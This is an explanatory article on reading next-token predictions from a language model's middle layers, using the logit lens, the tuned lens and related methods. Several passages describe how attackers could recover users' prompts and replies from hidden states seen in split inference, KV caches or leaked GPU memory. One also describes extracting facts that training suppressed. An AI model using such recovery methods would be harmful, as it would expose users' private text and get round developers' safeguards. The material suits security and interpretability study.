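# Do the right tokens appear in a language model's middle layers, and can attackers use them to recover text?

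## What does it mean for a token to appear before the last layer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To compute each token, the model passes lists of numbers through a series of processing stages called layers. Normally it converts only the last layer's output into a token, but researchers have found that they can often read the next token from a much earlier layer. This finding interests people who study how models work. It also worries people who care about privacy, because some ways of running a model hide the text from outsiders but let them see the numbers from its middle layers.

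Whether an attacker can recover the text depends on what "appear" means. A token can be readable at one layer and then be displaced by another token at a later layer. A token can also be settled at a layer, meaning that later layers won't change it, even though no one can tell this from that layer. Readable tokens may not be enough for an attacker to rebuild the text, and an attacker may be able to rebuild it even where no token is readable.

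### From tokens to scores

Software first splits the input into tokens. The splits vary between models and can look odd. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

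$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention adds its output. The result $h_\ell$, taken at one token position, is a hidden state. It equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, so a later layer can undo an earlier one only by adding something that cancels it. A hidden state from the middle has the same number of entries as one from the end, so we can try treating a middle one as if it were the last.

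After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

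LN stands for the rescaling, or normalisation. The highest-scoring token is the final token. The logit lens, the simplest way to read a middle layer, applies this last step to an earlier hidden state.

A decoding rule then picks the token that the user gets. Greedy decoding takes the final token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a different one. Either way, each run yields one new token. The software appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Attention computes vectors called keys and values for every position at every layer. The software stores these in a KV cache, so on later runs only the newest token has to pass through the layers.

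### Depth and position

"Early" can refer to depth, counted in layers, or to position, counted in tokens from the start of the text. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 12,600 hidden states, one for each combination of layer and position. Lincroft and colleagues arrange these in a grid with a row for each position and a column for each layer. When a token is said to appear early, "early" refers to depth, which is how far along a row the token appears.

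Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, a rule called causal masking. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change any earlier hidden state, which makes caching possible.

The model also computes scores at every position, including those inside the prompt. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it ranks candidates for the word after "The", for the word after "is", and so on. Generation uses only the ranking at the final "of", where "Rome" comes first. This confuses newcomers. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, an unplanned discussion of it took up much of the session.

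A token that appears before the last layer at one position does not reveal the rest of the sentence. Reading a 200-token reply this way requires hidden states from 200 positions, which the model produces over 200 runs.

However, each hidden state relates to two tokens. The hidden state at position $i$ starts as the embedding of token $i$, which the model has just read, and training pushes it towards token $i+1$. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, traced this change in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their example was a Wikipedia passage containing the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". The hidden state at "chord" decoded to "chord" through layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, and "itself" from there through layer 17. From layer 18 onwards it decoded to "into", the next word of the article.

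Lys and colleagues put the changeover around layer 17 of 26, based on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and counting a match anywhere in the top five as a hit. Tokens in the same sentence switch at different depths, so there is no sharp boundary. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output, so one matrix serves for both readings. Lys and colleagues describe this arrangement as uncommon in models above 70 billion parameters.

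Shallow hidden states therefore tend to reveal more of the prompt to an eavesdropper, and deep ones more of the reply. But a word that has dropped out of the top five may still be present in the vector in a form that this method misses.

### Final token and true token

In the same passage, the model's final prediction after "musical" is "instrument", but the article's next word is "chord". A middle layer that showed "instrument" would match the model's final prediction but not the article. Studies of how predictions form usually compare a layer's token with the model's final token, whether or not that token is correct. Lys and colleagues compared it with the actual next word, which even the last layer often fails to predict, so rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

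The gap can be wide. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models to count how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, answers 14 every time. (With commas between the words, it answers 10.) Venkatesh applied the logit lens at each layer and noted which number from 1 to 19 ranked highest, ignoring all other tokens:

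| After layer | 11 | 12 | 13 | 22–23 | 24–25 | 26–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked number | 14 | 4 | 17 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

The true answer leads for two layers near the end, and then the MLP in layer 26 restores the wrong one. Venkatesh also fitted a simple regression to the hidden states that predicted the true count almost perfectly through the early and middle layers and only slightly less well at the last. It may have picked up the length of the list instead, because length and count rise together in the 13 prompts used. Even so, an observer could use it to work out the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a similar pattern in letter counting. Averaged over about 100 samples, late layers suppress the correct count, with most of the suppression in the last two.

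"Correct" can also mean intended. For example, when a user misspells a word, we can ask whether a middle layer holds the word they meant.

These standards matter for attacks because attackers want different things. Someone eavesdropping on the counting model's reply wants "14", because the user received that answer, while someone trying to extract a fact that the model's developers suppressed wants the equivalent of "10".

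### First appearance, saturation and agreement

Three measures describe how a layer's top token relates to the final token. For a single position in a text, the first-appearance layer is the earliest layer at which the final token ranks first, and the saturation layer is the earliest layer from which the top token no longer changes. The agreement rate is calculated for each layer over many texts, as the share of positions at which that layer's top token equals the final token.

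In the counting example, the final token is "14". When only numbers are ranked, its first-appearance layer is 11 and its saturation layer is 26, more than half the model apart. When all tokens are ranked, Venkatesh found no number in first place before layer 22, so "14" cannot first appear earlier than that. A claim that an answer "emerges at layer 11" therefore needs checking for a restricted vocabulary.

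Geva and colleagues formally defined saturation in 2022. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. At one position, "toy" becomes the top prediction at layer 44 and remains so through the last layer. In another example, "artist" is the final prediction at two positions in the same text, but one saturates at layer 25 and the other at layer 40. The layer at which saturation happens therefore depends on the context as well as the word.

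An observer can confirm saturation only by checking later layers. To know that "toy" has settled at layer 44, they have to check layers 45 to 48. Layer 44 alone shows that "toy" is the leading candidate, but not whether it will remain so. In the counting model, an observer who saw only layer 24 would be misled.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) record both the first and the last time that a token crosses a given rank, and they call the agreement rate the "top-1 match rate". At any layer, the agreement rate is at least the share of positions that have already saturated and at most the share where the final token has already appeared. A high agreement rate can therefore include positions where the final token ranks first at that layer but temporarily loses first place in a later one.

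A high rate of agreement with the final token can also leave most sentences with at least one error. If a layer agreed with the final token at 90% of positions and the errors were independent, someone reading that layer would recover a 20-token sentence without error about 12% of the time. They would still recover most of the words, which could be enough to reveal the substance of a medical question or a business plan.

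### Who can observe hidden states

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can send and receive text but can't access the hidden states the model computes in between. A few other parties may have that access.

The clearest case is split inference, in which the user's device runs some of the layers and a company's server runs the rest. Fan and Wang (2026) explain in *What Does the Server See?* that models are split this way because phones cannot run a large model whole, vendors do not want to hand over all their weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and users do not want to send raw text. In the two-way version, the device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to the server, which finishes the computation and picks each token. The server therefore has the reply, and only the prompt remains hidden from it.

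A three-way version is meant to hide the reply too. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) studies a set-up in which the user keeps the head (the embedding and first layers) and the tail (the last layers and the unembedding matrix). The server runs the body in between, which is most of the model. Hidden states cross the network twice per run, from head to body and from body to tail, and the server sees both sets.

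Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and the reply 200. The first run sends all 50 prompt positions through the model, and each of the next 199 runs sends one more position. The last reply token never goes back in, so the server ends up with 249 hidden states from the head and 249 from the body. Most reply tokens leave one trace in the body's output at the previous position, as a prediction, and another in the head's output at their own position, as input. The trace in the head's output comes from the token the model actually emitted, even where sampling chose a token other than the final token.

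Both studies assume an "honest but curious" server, which follows the rules of the exchange but tries to learn what it can. Fan and Wang also give it the complete weights, making it a white-box attacker. Gu and colleagues give it slightly less information. It has the original weights of all three parts, but the user has since trained the head and tail further on private data.

Attackers can also target stored data. Each layer computes the keys and values in a KV cache directly from its hidden states, one set per token, and they remain after the run that produced them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) write in *Shadow in the Cache* that services almost always process and store them unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of cache would slow replies too much. Even services that run the model inside protected hardware often move the cache outside it. But not every provider leaves the cache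 unencrypted. OpenAI says in its documentation that it may store encrypted key and value tensors, without the tokens themselves, and that it can keep them for up to 24 hours for several of its earlier models.

The security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that on some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm graphics processors, one program could read data another had left in a small, fast part of memory. This data included the input to a model's output layer, which was enough to follow someone else's chat. Some vendors had released fixes by the time of publication, and Nvidia said its devices were unaffected.

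Newer protections do not fully prevent attackers from reading hidden states. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts data in transit and controls who may read a processor's main memory, but leaves its contents unencrypted. They add that most services run without the mode, which slows responses by roughly 10 to 20%. They focus on the theft of weights, but hidden states pass through the same memory and, in large installations, travel between machines over shared networks.

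Some leaks don't involve hidden states and would exist even if no token could be read from a middle layer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes attackers who infer tokens from the pattern of memory accesses during the embedding lookup.

### What an attacker may want to recover

A recovery attack reconstructs text from a model's internal numbers without access to the text itself. The attacker may want the model's reply, in which case the depth at which the output tokens appear is directly relevant.

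Attackers may also try to recover the prompt. Its tokens are inputs, so recovery depends mostly on how much information about each one remains in the hidden states, rather than on whether the next token has appeared yet. An attacker can use this information without decoding words directly from a layer. Fan and Wang, for example, search for an input that would reproduce the hidden states they observed.

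The remaining target is information that a model's developers tried to delete from it or trained it to withhold. An attacker seeking this information usually isn't spying on another person. Anyone with the weights can ask the model a question on their own machine and inspect every layer for a true answer that training has stopped the model from outputting.

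## How can a middle layer be read as words?

The simplest way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. (Logits are the scores before softmax.) For a hidden state $h$ from any layer, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

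The method needs no training, only the model's weights. But it rests on an assumption. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the vector, the last hidden state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' contributions to zero. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating those layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. A reading at layer 12 is therefore the token the model would rank first if layer 12 were the last layer.

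### A worked example

This example uses a model with three layers, hidden states of two numbers each and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding matrix holds one vector per token: (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". The example leaves out normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

A token's score is the sum of the products of matching entries. After layer 1 the hidden state is (0.2, 1.0), so "Paris" scores 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.0 = 0.4. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

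| After layer | Hidden state | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.4 → 12% | 1.2 → 27% | **2.0 → 61%** |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.6) | **2.0 → 47%** | 1.6 → 32% | 1.2 → 21% |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.2) | **3.0 → 74%** | 1.7 → 20% | 0.4 → 6% |

The final token, "Paris", first reaches the top rank at layer 2 and stays there, so layer 2 is both its first-appearance layer and its saturation layer. At that layer, the other two tokens still have a combined probability of 53%.

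### When the layout differs

Suppose layer 2 stored the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.6, 1.0), and layer 3 accounted for the swap. The model would still answer "Paris". But the logit lens would match each number with the wrong entry of the token vectors, so it would rank "the" first at layer 2, with 47%, even though the layer held the same information as before.

Real models have this problem to very different degrees. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from it before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. An observer could mistake that token for a prediction.

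The lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The most probable token at an early layer may therefore be one that the lens would favour in any sentence.

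### Learned corrections

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix both problems. It transforms the hidden state before applying the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate or stretch the vector, and the constant $b_\ell$ shifts it. Each layer has its own matrix and constant. In the swapped example, a matrix that exchanged the two numbers would bring "Paris" back to the top.

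To find $A$ and $b$, researchers run text through the model, leave the model's weights alone, and adjust the pair until the lens's probabilities $q$ come as close as possible to the final probabilities $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two match:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

In the original worked example, the divergence from the final output is 1.66 bits at layer 1 and 0.25 bits at layer 2. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

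On the language models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and was much less biased toward certain tokens. This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of hidden state. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses at the positions where a language model processes pieces of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one of four model pairs and lowered it for the other three.

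An eavesdropper with the weights could easily do the training, which takes under an hour on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs. The corrections also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B that worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a set trained on Vicuna itself. However, they used the transferred corrections with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. In a three-way split, the server would not have the fine-tuned model's unembedding matrix if the user had privately retrained the tail.

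A linear shortcut is a close relative with a different training target. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, recorded hidden states at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best turned the states of one layer into those of a later layer:

$$A_{\ell',\ell} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\,h_s^{\ell} - h_s^{\ell'} \rVert^2$$

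When a shortcut leads to the last layer, the model's usual final step turns the result into words. In the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2, this gave an agreement rate of 28 to 45%. The rate stayed more than 20 points above the rate for unaltered hidden states until layer 44. A shortcut can also join two middle layers, after which the model runs its remaining layers normally. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces the shortcut's large matrix with two narrow ones that together hold a fiftieth as many numbers.

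Yom Din and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, an older 24-layer model that fills in blanks. For the missing last word of "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", the unaltered state at layer 12 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies". The shortcut gave "2009" and "2008", and the complete model gave "september" and "november". Halfway through the model, the shortcut therefore produced dates, but not the months that the complete model predicted.

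### Trained exits and input embeddings

Developers can also train a model to give usable output from its middle layers. CALM, a 2022 method by Schuster and colleagues, relies on the observation that easy cases need fewer layers. Belrose and colleagues point out that this approach changes the training process, so it can't be used to study a model that already exists. A good prediction from such a model shows what a middle layer can be trained to produce, which may be more than an ordinary model's middle layer holds.

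The last option is to compare a hidden state with the model's input embeddings and find the token whose embedding it most resembles. Researchers use this, for example, to look for the intended word behind a misspelling. In models such as Gemma, which use the same matrix for input and output, this is almost the same calculation as the logit lens, and the score alone doesn't distinguish a remnant of the input from a prediction.

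These methods can give different top tokens for the same layer without any of them being faulty, because they address different questions:

| Method | What it scores | What needs training | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h$ | Nothing | What would the model output if the remaining layers added nothing? |
| Tuned lens | $Ah + b$ | A matrix and a constant per layer | Which final output does this state best predict? |
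| Linear shortcut | $Ah$ | A matrix per pair of layers | What will this state probably become at a later layer? |
| Trained exit | $h$ | The model itself | What can a model output here if trained to stop early? |
| Input embeddings | $h$, against the input vectors | Nothing | Which input token does this state resemble? |

### Has the model computed the token, or has the lens inferred it?

The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software describes its output as the best prediction that can be made from the intermediate state. This prediction may include words the model has not yet computed.

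In the worked example, suppose training left $A$ as the identity at layer 1 and set $b$ to (1.3, −0.8). The state (0.2, 1.0) would become (1.5, 0.2), which is the last hidden state, and the lens would show "Paris" at 74% after a single layer. The shift towards "Paris" would come entirely from the constant $b$, which is the same for every text. With varied training text, $b$ will favour whatever is common rather than "Paris" in particular.

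Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a very similar result in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Through the first third of the layers, the matrix in their tuned lens had almost no effect, and removing the constant made the readings nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Any improvement from the tuned lens at those depths therefore came from the constant, which does not depend on the text.

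Deeper in the model, the tuned lens does use the text, but it shows answers before the model has computed them. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until about 58%, then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

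*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why a fitted correction skips steps. Regression finds what the last layer usually contains when the current state is about, say, basketball. That includes associations which later layers would normally have to compute. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what happens to the output when the state changes by a tiny amount, too little to set off new computation. Its matrix is an average of derivatives:

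$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the changed state and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts, then scored $J_\ell h$ with the model's usual last step. Because later positions count too, a top token may be a word the model could use several tokens from now, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of the next token.

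To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six kinds of prompt whose answers depend on a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted token. The Jacobian lens recovered this word most often on all six, and the tuned lens came last overall. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the model.

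Skipping ahead helps someone trying to steal a reply, because they want "red" whether or not the model has reached it yet. It is a serious flaw for anyone trying to work out which layer performs a computation. None of the three methods gave meaningful readings in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, although *U-Space* reports that a newer variant, the R-Lens, reads early layers more cleanly.

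### Are early common words an artefact?

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find that very common words rank highest in early layers, so they tested whether the lens itself had produced the pattern. One worry was that training with KL divergence, which gives frequent tokens the most weight, might have taught the lens to handle little else.

They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, to roughly that of a word ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" remained the second most common top token in early layers. The tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the average in the final output, while the logit lens gave common words far too little probability at early layers.

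The plain logit lens shows almost the opposite pattern. In early layers, most of its top tokens are outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to failed decoding, because there are tens of thousands of these less common tokens and a meaningless reading will usually be one of them.

The retraining is decent evidence that uneven training did not create the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the common words come from the hidden state or from the constant $b$. A lens whose output didn't depend on the text would minimise its average divergence by giving every token its average final probability. It would pass the averaging check perfectly while always ranking the most common token first. The reweighting test doesn't rule out such a lens either, since a constant that raises "a" and "of" may also raise "the".

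Gupta and colleagues argue that an artefact would appear at every layer, because they train every layer's correction in the same way. But a lens falls back on averages only where the state contains little useful information, which is most likely in the early layers. The result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this explanation plausible, although it comes from a different model. An early "the" may therefore be either the model's guess or the lens's default.

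### Why a reading is only a correlation

All these lenses work on a copy of the hidden state. The remaining layers never receive the lens's result, and they may not use the part of the vector that produced it. Barez and colleagues therefore call the logit and tuned lenses correlational, meaning that a decoded token shows at most that someone can recover the information from the state, not that the model uses it. This distinction matters for claims about how or when a model arrives at an answer. It doesn't matter to an eavesdropper, because a recovered word reveals the text whether or not a later layer needs it.

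A philosophy student in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop gave a model pairs such as "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in earlier layers, before the final token "co", presumably the start of "copilot". That looks like a gender stereotype that later layers corrected. But the reading alone can't show whether "steward" affected the answer, and the student wasn't sure what general conclusion to draw.

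To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and run the remaining layers. One way is to erase a direction $w$ from it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Erasing the "Paris" direction (2, 0) from layer 2 of the worked example turns (1.0, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), and "Paris" drops to last place. If layer 3 still adds (0.5, −0.4), the final state is (0.5, 0.2), and "Paris" still ranks first with 44%. The answer therefore didn't depend on the "Paris" direction at layer 2, even though the token was readable there. In a real model, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the same information may remain elsewhere in the state or reach the output by another route.

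Belrose and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the tuned lens. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, replaced the state's value along each one with its average over the data, and measured the effect on the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was important to the lens was also important to the model. So the lens draws on parts of the state that the model uses, but this doesn't show that the particular token at the top of the lens's list plays a role in the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions for intermediate words such as "Mars" by erasing them. Erasing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing those of the other two lenses.

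Another test, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although the logit lens had ranked "France" first in that state and "Paris" only third. The top-ranked token was therefore a poor guide to how the state would affect the answer.

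Gupta and colleagues used patching to check the tuned lens independently. They copied states from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. They then tested whether the lens could predict where this switch happened, taking its prediction to be the first layer at which all the top tokens were valid answers. The prediction was accurate for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. For Llama3-8B it was too late, because "neutral", which was not one of the options, stayed among the top tokens.

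## How often, and how early, does the final token take the lead?

Halfway through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, the top token has settled at only about one position in eight. At about one position in three, the final token takes the lead for good only at the last layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, obtained these counts by reading every layer on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia articles. They also tested WikiLM, a 16-layer model whose vocabulary consists of whole words. Adding up their counts gives the share of positions that have saturated by each depth:

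| Layers completed | GPT-2 (24 layers) | WikiLM (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6% | 29% |
| Half | 12% | 35% |
| Three quarters | 27% | 54% |
| All but the last | 66% | 85% |

In WikiLM, about a quarter of positions saturate in the first three layers, fewer than a tenth in the next five, and more than half in the last five. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 saturates later because it spreads its computation over more layers. WikiLM may also saturate earlier because it was trained on the same collection of articles that the test examples came from.

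Geva and colleagues also looked at how a token takes the lead. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, whose weights $m_i$ depend on the text. Each term changes the score of a token $w$ by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. They examined the ten largest terms in each MLP update. When a token took the lead for good in GPT-2, the term that favoured it most among the ten raised its score by 8.5 on average. When a token lost the lead, the ten terms changed its score by only 0.1 on average. Tokens therefore lose the lead mainly because other tokens' scores rise, although in the last two layers some terms do lower the leading token's score.

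Lioubashevski and colleagues found that, in 60,000 tokens of news text, GPT2-XL tended to settle its five top-ranked tokens in order, from first to fifth. They included only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of layers, which leaves out the harder ones. The earlier "toy" example would not have qualified. A copy of GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same order down to fourth place, so the order comes at least partly from the architecture rather than from training.

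They also trained a simple classifier to tell from one hidden state which of the five ranks was still open. It was right 91.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. The full hidden state may therefore be a good indication of whether the leading token has settled, even though the top token alone is not.

### Common words lead first

Saturation counts don't show which tokens rank first before the final token does. Gupta and colleagues (revised March 2026) used the tuned lens to track these earlier leaders in four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, some after only two words ("Several different"), and recorded the top token at every layer as the model predicted what came next.

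At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia ranked first at more than 75% of positions, but at the final layer this was true at only about a third. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first at about 10% of positions in the early layers, and that share roughly quadrupled by the final layer. By then, another token had replaced about 80% of the very common tokens that ranked first at layer 1, and nearly all of the rarer ones.

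These figures allow a rough estimate of the agreement rate at layer 1. If very common tokens lead at 75% of positions and turn out to be the final token in 20% of those cases, they agree with the final token at about 15% of all positions. A lens that always showed the same token would agree only as often as that token was final. The ten most common tokens share about a third of final predictions, an average of roughly 3% each, and probably none of them reaches 15%. So the reading at layer 1, though wrong most of the time, probably does use the text a little, perhaps because the current word alone is informative ("of" is often followed by "the").

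### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues then sorted final tokens by part of speech, using 100,000 prefixes per category for each model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it close to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token matched the final token almost twice as often when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

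Some of this early success is luck. Suppose "the" led at 30% of positions in each of the first five layers, regardless of the text and independently from layer to layer. If the final token was "the", there would be an 83% chance that it had led in at least one of those layers. This is only an illustration, because real layers are not independent. A noun such as "shoulder" doesn't have this advantage, because no early layer puts it in the lead by default.

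Gupta and colleagues found the same order, with function words ahead of content words, when they recorded the last time the final token took the top rank. Brief lucky hits therefore can't be the whole explanation, though luck could still contribute. If "the" leads by default and is also the final token, nothing displaces it, and the position counts as settled from the start.

When the final token is "the", it has often taken the lead very early. But an eavesdropper who sees "the" at layer 1 can't assume it will be the final token, because for very common words the chance is about one in five.

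*Darkness Visible* (2026) supplies a baseline of a different kind, because it includes readings of the embedding, before any layer has run. The test used a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens, and it scored each reading against the actual next token in the text:

| After layer | Embedding | 1 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 22.7% | 34.4% | 39.0% |
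| Tuned lens | 3.5% | 9.0% | 16.2% | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens has an accuracy of 3.5% when applied to the embedding. Always answering "the" would do about as well, since Gupta and colleagues report that the word makes up 4 to 5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Halfway through the model, the lens's accuracy is well above that level but still less than half that of the final output.

With the tuned lens, the correct token led in at least one layer at 47% of positions, but it led after the last layer at only 39%. So at about 8% of positions, the correct token took the lead and then lost it. Someone who could look at every layer would see the correct token in the lead more often than the model outputs it, but would have no simple way of knowing which layer had it.

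The same study shows that part of speech is only a rough guide to how early the final token takes the lead. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" leads from the first layer, although it is a name. In a harder example, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh layer, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" takes the lead only in the twelfth. The timing seems to depend on how strongly the preceding words determine the next one. Function words are often easy to predict from those words, and so are some names.

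### The first token of a fact comes last

Facts that span several tokens make this clearer. Gupta and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City", and recorded when each token of the answer first ranked first. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token long | Layer 15 | – | – |
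| Three tokens long | Layer 27 | Layer 20 | Layer 12 |

Llama3-8B showed a similar gap, with one-token answers appearing at about layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers at about layer 25. Once "New York" is in the text, the model needs little further computation to predict "City", but before that it has to retrieve the place from its weights. This order is unhelpful to someone reading a middle layer, because at layer 20 of Pythia they would often be able to read the end of a name but not its beginning, which usually identifies the person or place.

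The three averages for longer answers come from different sets of facts, with 409 prompts for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. They include only answers the model got right, because a correct answer has a known length, whereas a wrong one may run on into ordinary text.

In a separate test on wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to mark where each mistaken fact ended. The first token still needed more layers than the third, and in two-token answers it needed more than the second. But the first token of a longer answer did not need more layers than a one-token answer. So the finding that longer answers need more layers for their first token holds only when the model knows the fact.

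The position of the evidence in the prompt can also affect how long the answer stays unsettled. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions along with several documents, one of which contained the answer, and measured the gap between the layer where the correct token first led and the layer where it led for good. The gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt and narrower when it was at the beginning or end.

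### Do harder problems use more layers?

If easy words settle early, hard problems might settle late. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories about families. In one two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The answer is always one of 14 single tokens, so guessing among them at random would be right about 7% of the time.

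They applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length. In every model, words for family relations became readable around two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories, but in several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

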